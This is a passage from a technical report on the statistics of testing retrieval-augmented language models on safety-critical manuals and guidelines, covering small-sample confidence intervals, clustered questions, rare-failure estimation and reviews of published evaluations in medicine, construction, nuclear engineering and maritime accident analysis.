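The rewriting step repaired many errors but also created some. The checker still flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, and 17 of these came from the corrections. For instance, the checker sometimes marked a true claim as refuted, and GPT-5.4 then replaced it with a false one. For a safety document, it would be better to send refuted claims to a person than to let a model rewrite them unsupervised.

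Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7 percent, contained a real error. That figure covers only errors the checker still flagged at the end. The physician's review implies that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were also wrong, or roughly one for every four answers. All five errors the physician found were slight distortions, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170, but a slightly wrong threshold can still change treatment.

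None of the seven steps looked for recommendations the answers had left out, so an answer like A would have passed them all. The second judge was also the model that had written the answers, which makes it more likely to miss its own errors, and one physician did all the expert review. Model fees for the whole project came to $51.82, so extra runs cost little compared with an expert's time. But the estimate of undetected errors depends on that expert's 100 judgments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 6.7 percent. That range corresponds to between one undetected wrong claim in every 20 answers and one in every two.

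## What can a test on a few dozen questions show?

The cardiology study's estimate of undetected errors was so imprecise because it depended on one physician's 100 judgments, and many expert tests are smaller. Suppose the plant's experts grade the valve system's answers to 40 questions and find no critical errors. A system that makes a critical error in 3 percent of its answers would still have about a 30 percent chance of making none in 40 answers.

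### When nothing goes wrong

If *p* is the true rate of critical errors and the answers are independent, the chance that all *n* answers are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean test becomes, so a clean test is evidence against high rates. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

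If a system answers 40 questions without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is 7.2 percent. The true rate could be higher, but then the chance of getting 40 answers without an error would be less than one in twenty.

The limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

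| Clean answers | Upper limit on the error rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A team needs 59 answers with no critical errors to show that the rate of such errors is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. If the team allows one critical error, it needs 93 answers to show a rate below 5 percent.

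The team has to choose between those two plans before it starts. If it instead stops at 59 questions when there are no errors, and otherwise continues to 93 and allows one error, the system gets two chances to pass. A system with a true error rate of 5 percent will then pass 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The limit also holds only if the questions are a random sample of what technicians will ask and the grader catches every critical error. If the grader catches only 90 percent of them, the limit for 40 clean answers rises from 7.2 to 8.0 percent.

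An upper limit can mislead anyone who uses it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. For example, a team could compute a separate limit for each of four kinds of critical error from the same 40 clean answers. Adding the four limits gives 29 percent, although the upper limit on the combined rate of all four kinds, computed from the same answers, is only 7.2 percent.

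A Bayesian calculation gives an estimate of the error rate, but it needs a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is assumed equally plausible, the average estimate after 40 clean answers is 2.4 percent. Another common assumption, which favours rates near 0 and 100 percent, gives 1.2 percent. Both assumptions are meant to be neutral, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such assumptions can lead to conflicting advice, and recommend using whatever real information is available.

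### An interval with no width

The most familiar confidence interval relies on the normal distribution. For an observed share of correct answers *s*, it is

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests with many questions. In a small test, it fails when every answer is correct, which is when safety teams most need it. If all 40 answers are correct, *s* is 1, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent. Three correct answers out of three would give the same interval.

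Three other methods avoid this problem. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate whose margin of error includes the observed score. A true rate of 95 percent implies some scatter, even if the observed score is 100 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval works in much the same way but uses exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation. The third method is Bayesian and starts by treating all rates as equally plausible. The test results then give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + correct answers and 1 + wrong answers, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution.

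| Method | 40 of 40 correct | 38 of 40 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% to 100% | 88.2% to 101.8% |
| Wilson | 91.2% to 100% | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 91.2% to 100% | 83.1% to 99.4% |
| Beta posterior | 91.4% to 99.9% | 83.5% to 98.5% |

(The earlier limit of 7.2 percent would put accuracy above 92.8 percent. The table's intervals reach lower because they allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side, while the earlier limit puts the whole 5 percent on one side.)

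Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often 95 percent intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100 percent and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which resamples the test's own results, also fell short. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95 percent at every size.

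The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, including many near 50 percent. It understates the problem for safety tests, which usually concern systems that are nearly always right. If the valve system's true accuracy is 97 percent, about 30 percent of 40-question tests will have no errors, and each of those will give an interval of 100 to 100 percent, which excludes the true accuracy.

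Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Beta intervals to Clopper-Pearson, which is usually wider than necessary. For a safety claim, though, the slight extra width is acceptable because Clopper-Pearson's coverage never falls below the stated level. All three intervals take a line or two of code in standard software, and the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the normal interval.

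### Forty questions from four manuals

All of these methods assume that the questions are independent. But test questions often come in groups, because an expert who has a manual open will write ten questions about it. If the search handles that manual badly, perhaps because its tables are scanned images, several of the ten answers will fail together.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

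Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per document, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of two questions from the same document. If ρ is 0, sharing a document makes no difference, and if it is 1, the system gets either all the questions on a document right or all of them wrong.

With 40 questions from four manuals and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 40 questions therefore give about as much information as 40 ÷ 2.8 = 14 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean test rises from 7 percent to 19 percent.

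Writing more questions about the same four manuals hardly helps. Eighty questions on those manuals would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 20, the number of manuals divided by ρ. Forty questions spread over 20 manuals would be equivalent to 33.

The effect can be large. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the shared passages, the standard error of a model's score tripled. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10 percent. Rewordings of one question also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats them as one unit. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

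Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested in November how well the formula predicts the spread of real scores. The first test used school mathematics problems generated from templates, in which only details such as names and numbers change. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100, varied the number of templates, and measured how much a small model's score varied from one draw of problems to another:

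| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals had nearly the same width in every row, so a reader could not have noticed the problem from a report of the 10-template test.

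Qiu then estimated ρ from 15 separate source questions and got 0.74. From that value, the textbook formula predicts that scores from 10 templates vary 2.8 times as much as scores from 100. The measured ratio on held-out problems was 3.5. The formula's prediction was too low because the 100-template tests used a large share of the available templates, so their scores varied less than scores from independent draws would have. After a correction for this, the median prediction across 20 attempts was also 3.5, though single predictions were off by as much as 16 percent.

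The second test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. ρ was only 0.037 on this set, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

A plant doesn't know its own ρ until it has measured it, and the answer makes a great difference to what 40 clean answers from four manuals show:

| ρ | Independent questions that the 40 are worth | Upper limit if all 40 are clean |
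|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7% |
| 0.037 (code repositories) | 30 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 19% |
| 0.74 (mathematics templates) | 5 | 44% |

A clean test can't be used to estimate ρ, because every answer has the same score. Even with some errors, four manuals are too few. Qiu tried a standard remedy, resampling whole sources from within a test, and the resulting intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time with 10 templates and never with a single repository. When Qiu widened the ordinary interval using a ρ from outside the test, it contained the true score between 93 and 98 percent of the time. The plant could estimate ρ from the ordinary errors in earlier tests of the same system, though critical errors may cluster differently. Qiu also cautions that ρ is specific to a model and a benchmark, so a new model may need a new estimate.

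### Asking the same questions again

Running the system takes far less work than writing a reference, so an evaluator could ask each of the 40 questions ten times and report 400 answers. If all 400 were clean, the rule of three would seem to put the error rate below 1 percent.

Suppose the system always fails on 5 percent of the questions technicians ask, because the search never finds the right page. A sample of 40 questions has a 13 percent chance of including none of these, and rerunning the same 40 questions doesn't lower that chance. With 400 different questions, the chance is less than one in a hundred million.

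Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

Total variance = variance between questions + variance between runs of the same question

Running each question more times reduces only the second term. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. In that example, no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

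Repeated runs still help catch random slips like the one in answer B. If the digits of the torque get swapped in one run out of twenty, a single run has a 5 percent chance of showing the error, and ten runs have a 40 percent chance. The ten runs still count as only one question, so the team should average the runs for each question first and then compute the interval from the 40 averages. For critical errors, it can instead count a question as failed if any run fails, as long as it states this in the report.

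Miller advises against removing the randomness from a model's answers by lowering its "temperature" setting, unless the system will run that way in use. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour. It can turn a question that the model gets right 60 percent of the time into one that it always gets right, which hides the errors it would otherwise make.

### Telling two systems apart

A plant choosing between two RAG systems should test both on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Some questions are hard for any system, so if the two were given different questions, one could score higher just because its questions were easier.

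When two systems answer the same 40 questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. The probability that the same system, whichever it is, wins all of them would be about 6 percent for five questions and 3 percent for six. To meet the usual 5 percent standard, one system must therefore win at least six questions and lose none, a difference of 15 percentage points. If it loses one, it must win at least eight.

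Two systems rarely differ by such a margin in critical errors. If one makes three on the 40 questions and the other makes none, equally good systems would differ by at least that much a quarter of the time by chance. The team may reasonably prefer the system with none, but it has not shown that this system is safer.

Larger tests have the same difficulty with smaller differences. Sida Wang works through HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

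| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
| Question by question, one run | 8 points |
| Separate scores, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Question by question, averaged runs | 2 to 4 points |

Similar models do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes most of the variation between questions. Most of the remaining variation is between runs, and averaging over runs reduces it. The advice against counting runs as questions still applies. Ten runs can show more clearly which of two systems is better on questions like these, but they can't show how the systems would do on a kind of question that the test leaves out.

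A difference that would be significant if it appeared may still fail to appear, so planners also ask how often a test would detect it. Miller gives a formula for this:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* ÷ *d*²

*V* is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a question, and *d* is the true difference that the test should detect four times out of five. Since *d* is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many questions. In Miller's example, detecting 3 points takes 969 questions. (The example appears to contain a slip, since the correlation it assumes gives a smaller *V* and an answer of 727. Either number is far beyond most expert tests.)

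Some researchers have tried to shrink tests by choosing the most informative questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, checked several such methods on hundreds of models. They measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark had to be for a reduced version to rank the pair correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With 10 questions chosen at random from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the scores had to be 20 points apart. One selection method, tinyBenchmarks, reduced that to 12.5. On the harder MMLU-Pro, even the best method couldn't reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart with 10 questions.

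The method behind that best result chose its questions using the earlier results of up to 300 other models, and no plant has such results for its own manuals. With about 250 questions or more, random choice did roughly as well as the clever methods. The models in a real comparison also often perform similarly. Among 32 models of similar size, 51 percent of the pairs were too close for a 25-question test to rank reliably.

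Comparing many systems also raises the risk that a difference will look significant by luck. Five systems make ten pairs, and across ten tests the chance of at least one such result is well above 5 percent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every pair it tests, so users can't pick out the favourable ones. It also handles grouped questions and calculates how many questions a comparison needs.

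### Choosing the risky questions

A random sample spends most of its questions where little can go wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the technicians' questions involve isolating a line. A random 40 would contain two of them on average, and 13 percent of the time it would contain none. The team could instead choose 20 questions about isolation and 20 about everything else. If all the answers are clean, the upper limits are:

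| | 40 random questions (2 on isolation) | 20 on isolation, 20 on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors in answers about isolation | 78% | 14% |
| Critical errors in other answers | 8% | 14% |
| Critical errors in all answers | 7% | 13% |

The team learns much more about isolation and less about the system as a whole, which is usually worthwhile for a safety test.

However, the raw error rate then no longer describes ordinary use. If four of the 20 isolation answers fail and all the others pass, the raw rate across the 40 answers is 10 percent. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the team has to weight each group by its share of real questions. If isolation questions make up 5 percent of those, the estimate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0% = 1 percent. The team needs a log of real questions to know these shares.

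The weights also make the combined estimate unstable. Each failure on isolation adds a quarter of a point, but one failure among the other 20 answers would add 4.75 points and raise the estimate from 1 to almost 6 percent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in automated testing. If too few samples come from some of the places where failures happen, the few failures found there get enormous weights, and the estimate can vary widely or collapse. A team that oversamples should therefore report the two groups separately. It should also keep a reasonable number of ordinary questions, because its idea of what is risky may be wrong.

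### Failures too rare to sample

Some teams will want to show that critical errors happen less than once in 1,000 or 100,000 answers. At such low rates, ordinary sampling soon requires too many answers to be practical. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error one-tenth of that rate, takes ten million answers.

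They reduced the number by using the fact that failures cluster. They again used school mathematics problems built from templates, with about 100,000 versions of each. For one template, 82 percent of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b-low occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. They first sampled all versions equally. They then identified which values appeared in the failures, sampled those values more often, and repeated this ten times. They weighted each failure by the probability of drawing its version under equal sampling, divided by the probability of drawing it under the skewed sampling. They always mixed in some equal sampling so that no version got an extreme weight.

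In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than equal sampling for the same precision. The reduction was usually between about 1 and 17 times, with little or none where failures were common and scattered. The results also showed differences between models that would look equal on ordinary tests. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9 percent accurate had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent.

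Even a 156-fold reduction would leave about 64,000 of the ten million answers, far too many for an expert to read. The approach suits questions whose right answer software can look up. Engineers at a plant could generate thousands of questions from its torque tables, by valve model and bolt size, and check the numbers automatically. They couldn't do the same for whole procedures without a grader they trusted. The study also used small models and counted a failure only when most of several runs were wrong, which filters out random errors.

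Other methods look for rare bad answers to a single question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a distribution that favours harmful answers and reweights the results. For most of the harmful requests it tested, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but periodically moves its sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to fail.

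For the valve question, these methods could estimate how often the system swaps the digits of one torque value. They wouldn't show which of next month's questions will get answers that omit a lockout step, because they only measure errors on a fixed question.

A sophisticated method's estimate of zero needs the same caution as zero failures in a small test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches for inputs that trigger a failure, often finds none when the failure is very rare and then estimates its probability as zero.

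### Is a small expert test worth doing?

Finding no critical errors in 40 expert-graded questions can't justify letting people follow the system's answers unchecked. If technicians ask 1,000 questions a month, the upper limit of 7.2 percent allows 72 critical errors a month, which no plant would accept. A sceptic could conclude that such a test is a waste of the experts' time.

A small test can still reject a system that fails often. In NOHARM, the medical benchmark, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 percent for the best system to 24.6 percent for the worst. On 40 random cases, the chance of finding no such error would be about 1 in 80,000 for a system with the worst rate and 31 percent for one with the best. Requiring 40 clean answers is a severe standard even for good systems, since it would reject one with a 1 percent error rate about a third of the time.

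A small test can also show roughly where a new model ranks among familiar ones. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, had six OpenAI models answer 50 questions ten times each, then used a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers to place it in the ranking. With 20 of the questions, the most likely position had a probability of at least 65 percent. With 10 or fewer, it could drop below 50 percent. The ranking is coarse, because the questions were deliberately hard and the known models were far apart, with scores from 14 to 82 percent. A plant could still use such a test to find out that a cheap model is much weaker than the one it uses now.

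In a test of this size, failures are more informative than successes. If 40 answers contain no critical errors, the true rate of such errors could still be anywhere from zero to 7 percent. But a single answer that omits a lockout proves that the system can leave it out, and the team can start tracing the cause the same day. If three of 40 answers contain critical errors, the true rate is above 2 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the questions are independent. Most plants would need no larger test to decide against deploying the system.

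## What have tests on real technical documents found?

Most published tests of RAG systems on technical documents use between 10 and 220 questions, so nearly all have the weaknesses of small tests. This section starts with the tests on clinical guidelines because they describe their references and grading in the most detail, which makes the gaps in the engineering studies easier to see.

### Neurology guidelines

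In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote ten questions on each of 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half of the 130 questions ask for a fact and half describe a patient. The researchers, all practising neurologists, also wrote sample answers. In late 2024 they put each question four times to seven language models without retrieval, to GPT-4o with the guidelines in a searchable collection, and to a Llama model that searched the web.

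Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.915. They rated an answer "wrong" if it failed to address the question or contained incorrect, very incomplete or potentially dangerous information. No other study here comes closer to counting critical errors, although the "wrong" category also includes harmless non-answers.

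| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 313 | 147 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 with web search | 349 | 116 | 55 |
| GPT-4o with the guidelines | 450 | 51 | 19 |

Access to the guidelines cut GPT-4o's wrong answers from 11.5 to 3.7 percent. The ratings of its answers with the guidelines differed between runs on only 15 of the 130 questions, so the extra runs add little information. With each question counted once, the 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 8.4 percent for wrong answers and 80 to 91 percent for correct ones. Treating all 520 answers as independent would narrow the interval for wrong answers to 2.4 to 5.6 percent. Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow, because the ten questions on each guideline are not independent either.

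Some of the errors closely resemble those in the three valve answers. Without retrieval, a model gave the temperature required for diagnosing brain death as 32°C instead of 36°C, and another answer relied on a 2010 protocol that had since been replaced. With retrieval, an answer drew on the right guideline but did not mention that the recommended treatment was off-label (not approved by regulators for that use).

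With the guidelines, GPT-4o also did better on factual questions (92 percent correct) than on patient cases (82 percent). The researchers suggest that patient descriptions share less wording with the guidelines, which makes the right passage harder to find.

A second study, *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025), put the same 130 questions to three versions of the search service Perplexity. Each version searched the open web in one test and only two neurology websites in another. Blinded neurologists again rated the answers. Limiting the search to those two sites raised the share of correct answers from 60 to 78 percent for the weakest version, and from about 80 to nearly 90 percent for the two stronger ones.

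In the stronger versions, almost all the gain came from inaccurate answers becoming correct, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. Anyone who looked only at the share of correct answers would have overestimated how much the restriction improved safety.

The researchers also tested OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that searches biomedical literature, and the neurologists rated 429 of its 520 answers correct. OpenEvidence gave the same text all four times it was asked a question, so only 130 of the answers were distinct. Since 429 is not a multiple of four, at least one text apparently got two different ratings.

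### An oral-cancer guideline and graders who could tell

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions on the German guideline for oral cancer. Two reviewers independently extracted the reference answers from the guideline, and a senior consultant helped settle differences. Six systems answered every question three times, giving 900 answers. One system was a custom version of ChatGPT with the guideline uploaded, another searched scientific literature, and four were open-weight models without retrieval.

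Three surgeons scored the answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the systems' names. The custom ChatGPT averaged 3.80 for accuracy, the literature search 3.50, and the other four between 2.54 and 2.86. Differences between questions accounted for 71 percent of the variance in these scores. By the design-effect formula, the 150 answers from each system therefore provide at most as much information as about 62 independent answers.

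Even with the names hidden, citations could reveal which answers came from the custom ChatGPT. It cited the guideline in 89 percent of its answers, compared with 6 to 25 percent for the four models without retrieval. The researchers therefore ran a second test in July 2026, in which five models answered with and without passages from the guideline and software deleted the citations. The surgeons still guessed correctly which answers had used the guideline 98.5 percent of the time.

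Raters may have identified the source of many answers by their length, which averaged 484 words without retrieval and 264 with it. The researchers also suspect that experts recognise answers based on a guideline because they are more complete. The surgeons' average score for the custom ChatGPT rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between the two rounds, which Vollmer and colleagues consider consistent with bias in favour of such answers. Neither neurology study reports checking whether its raters could guess the source of an answer, so their blinding may have failed in the same way.

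Because of this, the researchers also used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, without showing it how each answer had been produced. Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.64 points (95% interval 0.47 to 0.80) on the judge's scores and by almost the same amount, 0.61, on the surgeons' scores. The three weakest models gained the most. The judge found hallucinations, meaning invented details or claims that contradict the reference or established knowledge, in 42 percent of answers without retrieval and 4 percent with it. For most of the models, the 4 percent is 2 answers out of 50, with an interval of 1 to 13 percent.

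The researchers had validated the judge against the surgeons' scores, so it may share the surgeons' bias. They therefore relied mostly on figures that software computed from the search logs. The search found 92 percent of the guideline sections behind the reference answers, and between 51 and 89 percent of citations were grounded, compared with none without retrieval. Some rise in the last figure was guaranteed, because a model cannot cite a passage it never received. These measures need no human judgment, but they are weak evidence of whether the answers are correct.

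The two rounds gave conflicting hallucination rates. In the first round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3 percent of answers from Mistral Small without retrieval and 7.3 percent of answers from the custom ChatGPT, which makes retrieval look harmful. In the second round, the judge found hallucinations in 36 percent of Mistral's answers without retrieval.

In the second round, the surgeons flagged 16.5 percent of all answers and the judge flagged 18.2 percent, so the judge was not simply harsher than people. The surgeons probably applied a stricter standard than in the first round, although the written definitions were similar. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare, even within the same study.

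In another test, the researchers skipped the search and gave the model DeepSeek the right section of the guideline. Its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96, so the search had evidently caused much of its earlier error. None of its 50 answers contained a hallucination, although with so few answers the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent.

### Construction specifications: a few passages or the whole document?

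Language models can now process long documents all at once, so a team could supply a whole manual instead of searching it for relevant passages. Samsami and Sayed (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, compared the two approaches for road-construction inspectors. They used seven public documents from Connecticut's transport department and two federal agencies, ranging from a scaffold guide to the drawings for one bridge. The research team wrote ten questions with reference answers for each document.

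Three inexpensive models answered the questions with no document, with five retrieved passages, and with the full document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers out of 5. A licensed engineer rated 75 of the 600 answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Claude's scores were within one point of the engineer's on 82.7 percent of those answers and averaged 0.41 points lower.

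Without a document, the models averaged about 2.7, and the judge found 56 to 64 percent of their answers factually unacceptable. With five passages, they averaged between 3.95 and 4.17, and the share of unacceptable answers fell to 7, 10 and 19 percent (5, 7 and 13 answers out of 70). The confidence interval for that share is 3 to 16 percent for the best model and 11 to 29 percent for the worst.

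Supplying the full document raised scores by another 0.11 to 0.17 points on the questions where both methods were possible, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Full documents also required about 35 times as much text per question. The longest document, a 247-page manual, was too long to supply in full and was also the hardest for the models to use with retrieval.

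The share of unacceptable answers combines failures to answer with false answers. An answer stating that the model has no access to the drawings gets the same score of 1 as an answer with an invented cable diameter. Samsami and Sayed write that models without documents rarely declined to answer. Yet they print nine answers from such models, all on the bridge drawings, and eight of them decline or hedge while one gives a definite wrong figure. The 56 to 64 percent share is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model without documents would mislead an inspector.

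One of the printed examples also shows how hard it is to trace an error. Two models correctly output the name of the engineer listed on a drawing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash output that the information was missing. The paper attributes this error to the search failing to retrieve the relevant text for Gemini. But the search ranked passages by their similarity to the question, so all three models should have received the same five. If so, the name was in the text Gemini received, and the error occurred when it generated the answer.

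Retrieval helped most with the bridge drawings, where the average score rose from 1.70 to 4.07, and least with a widely published digest of safety standards, where it rose from 3.49 to 4.04. This is partly because documents with low initial scores have more room to improve. But a model also plausibly needs the most help with documents it has never seen, which would include a plant's valve manual.

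Each search covered only the document that the question came from, so the test could not reveal errors from retrieving the wrong document, as happened in the coke-plant reports that cited another plant's permit.

### Spent nuclear fuel: one report, twelve questions

*RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG system for nuclear engineers that can also retrieve descriptions of figures. The main test has 12 questions, all drawn from a 27-page report on designing a storage facility for used nuclear fuel, with expert reference answers. Three questions concern a diagram, and others ask for values such as the amount of plutonium a doorway monitor must detect. Experts scored the generated answers, and the paper does not mention blinding.

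For answers with both explanation and numbers, the correctness score usually gives 60 percent of the weight to an expert's rating of the meaning and 40 percent to numerical closeness:

Numerical score = 1 − |value in the answer − reference value| ÷ reference value

This formula is lenient on dangerous mistakes. A torque of 58 N·m where the manual specifies 85 gets a numerical score of 0.68, and if the expert gives full marks for meaning, the total is 0.87. When an answer contains several candidate values, the scorer uses the closest one, which rewards hedging. The formula can suit a rough physical estimate, but an answer that gives a torque or an alarm threshold should fail if the value is outside a fixed tolerance.

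With 250 documents in the collection, RADIANT-LLM scored 0.875 for correctness, and 8.3 percent of its claims were unsupported. ChatGPT with web search scored 0.779, but only 5.6 percent of its claims were unsupported. GPT-5.2 with no outside sources scored 0.468, and 48.6 percent of its claims were unsupported. RADIANT-LLM cited the page or section the experts expected on 10 of the 12 questions (interval 55 to 95 percent), and the general-purpose systems never did.

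The researchers also varied the size of the collection from 1 to 250 documents. With 100 documents, they ran the test twice under identical settings:

| Run with 100 documents | Correctness | Unsupported claims | Required facts recovered from the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.599 | 46.7% | 8.3% |
| Second | 0.938 | 0% | 100% |

In the first run, the answer about detecting plutonium left out the limit on false alarms. Ndum and colleagues attribute the poor run to the randomness of language models and regard the system as robust because performance recovered in the second run. That conclusion is too generous, because an engineer who asks a question usually gets one run and can't tell if it is the bad one. The researchers did not repeat the test at any other collection size, so the only evidence on how often this happens is one poor run out of ten, which is compatible with a rate anywhere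 from 2 to 40 percent.

### References written by models, and grades nobody checked

Hwang and Lee (2026, *Nuclear Compliance*) used a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write 220 questions and reference answers from sub-clauses of an international nuclear safety standard. Four models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, then answered the questions with retrieval. Software, not experts, graded the answers, using BERTScore to measure how closely each one resembled the reference and checking whether it cited the right clause.

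Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest median BERTScore. Hwang and Lee link this to its strong results on a general benchmark, but a model's answers may well resemble its own writing more than other models' answers do, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The citation scores are more informative because the clause numbers come from the standard itself. A citation earned 1 point for the right sub-clause and half a point for only the right requirement. Averages ranged from 0.46 for GPT-5.2 to 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 220 questions, each average is accurate to within about 0.07, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But it may have little to do with the language models, because each developer's model used a different embedding model for its search, and GPT-5.2's had by far the lowest score on a retrieval benchmark.

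*Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 against 58 safety requirements that experts had written for the camera and sensor software of a self-driving car. GPT-3.5 had to derive each requirement from a description of a component and its weakness. It did this without retrieval, with ordinary retrieval, and with agents that searched and summarised each document. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers, and no expert reviewed them.

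The three methods got almost the same scores for similarity to the experts' requirements. One question concerned a camera that works badly in rain. The expert required that this not lead to wrong estimates of where other vehicles are. GPT-3.5 wrote much the same without retrieval, but with the agents it wrote that the car should also use radar or lidar. Both answers scored 4.5 out of 5, although an expert would notice that the first states what must not happen and the second proposes a design, and might prefer either.

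The agents did far better on measures of whether the answer matched the retrieved context. In the printed example, however, that "context" was a model-written summary, and the final answer repeats one of its sentences word for word. The high score shows that the model copied its own summary accurately, but not that the summary was faithful to the standards.

Wagner, Sedrakyan and van Hillegersberg also used one model, Mistral 7B, to both write and grade answers in *Automated Evaluation of RAG Systems for Customer Support in Automotive Applications*. They tested only ten real customer questions, all about vehicle filters. The median correctness score was 10 out of 10, and one answer scored too low to reach the customer because of its tone. Even if an expert had confirmed all ten answers as correct, that result would be consistent with a true error rate of 26 percent.

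*Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests a system that reads a description of an accident, retrieves similar past cases and writes a probable cause. The study uses 13,329 reports from South Korea's maritime safety tribunal, an unusually good source of reference answers because the tribunal investigated each accident and published its causes. The researchers held out about 2,000 reports for testing.

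| Measure | Without past cases | With past cases |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 3.34 | 3.72 |
| Embedding similarity to the tribunal's text | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| Main group of causes identified correctly | 77.1% | 77.4% |

The judge's scores improved clearly, but the other two measures barely changed. The improvement could be real, because embedding similarity often misses factual differences and the groups of causes came from keyword rules. But the judge could also have favored answers with more specific detail. Having accident investigators grade a few dozen answers would have helped to decide between these explanations.

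Without past cases, the model attributed one explosion to alcohol vapour because the crew had been drinking, but it correctly identified propane when given past cases. Still, a past case can only make a cause more plausible, and investigators need evidence from the accident itself to establish it. A system that relies on past cases could do well on average and still be wrong about unusual accidents, which may be the ones investigators can learn the most from.

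### What users think, and a test still to come

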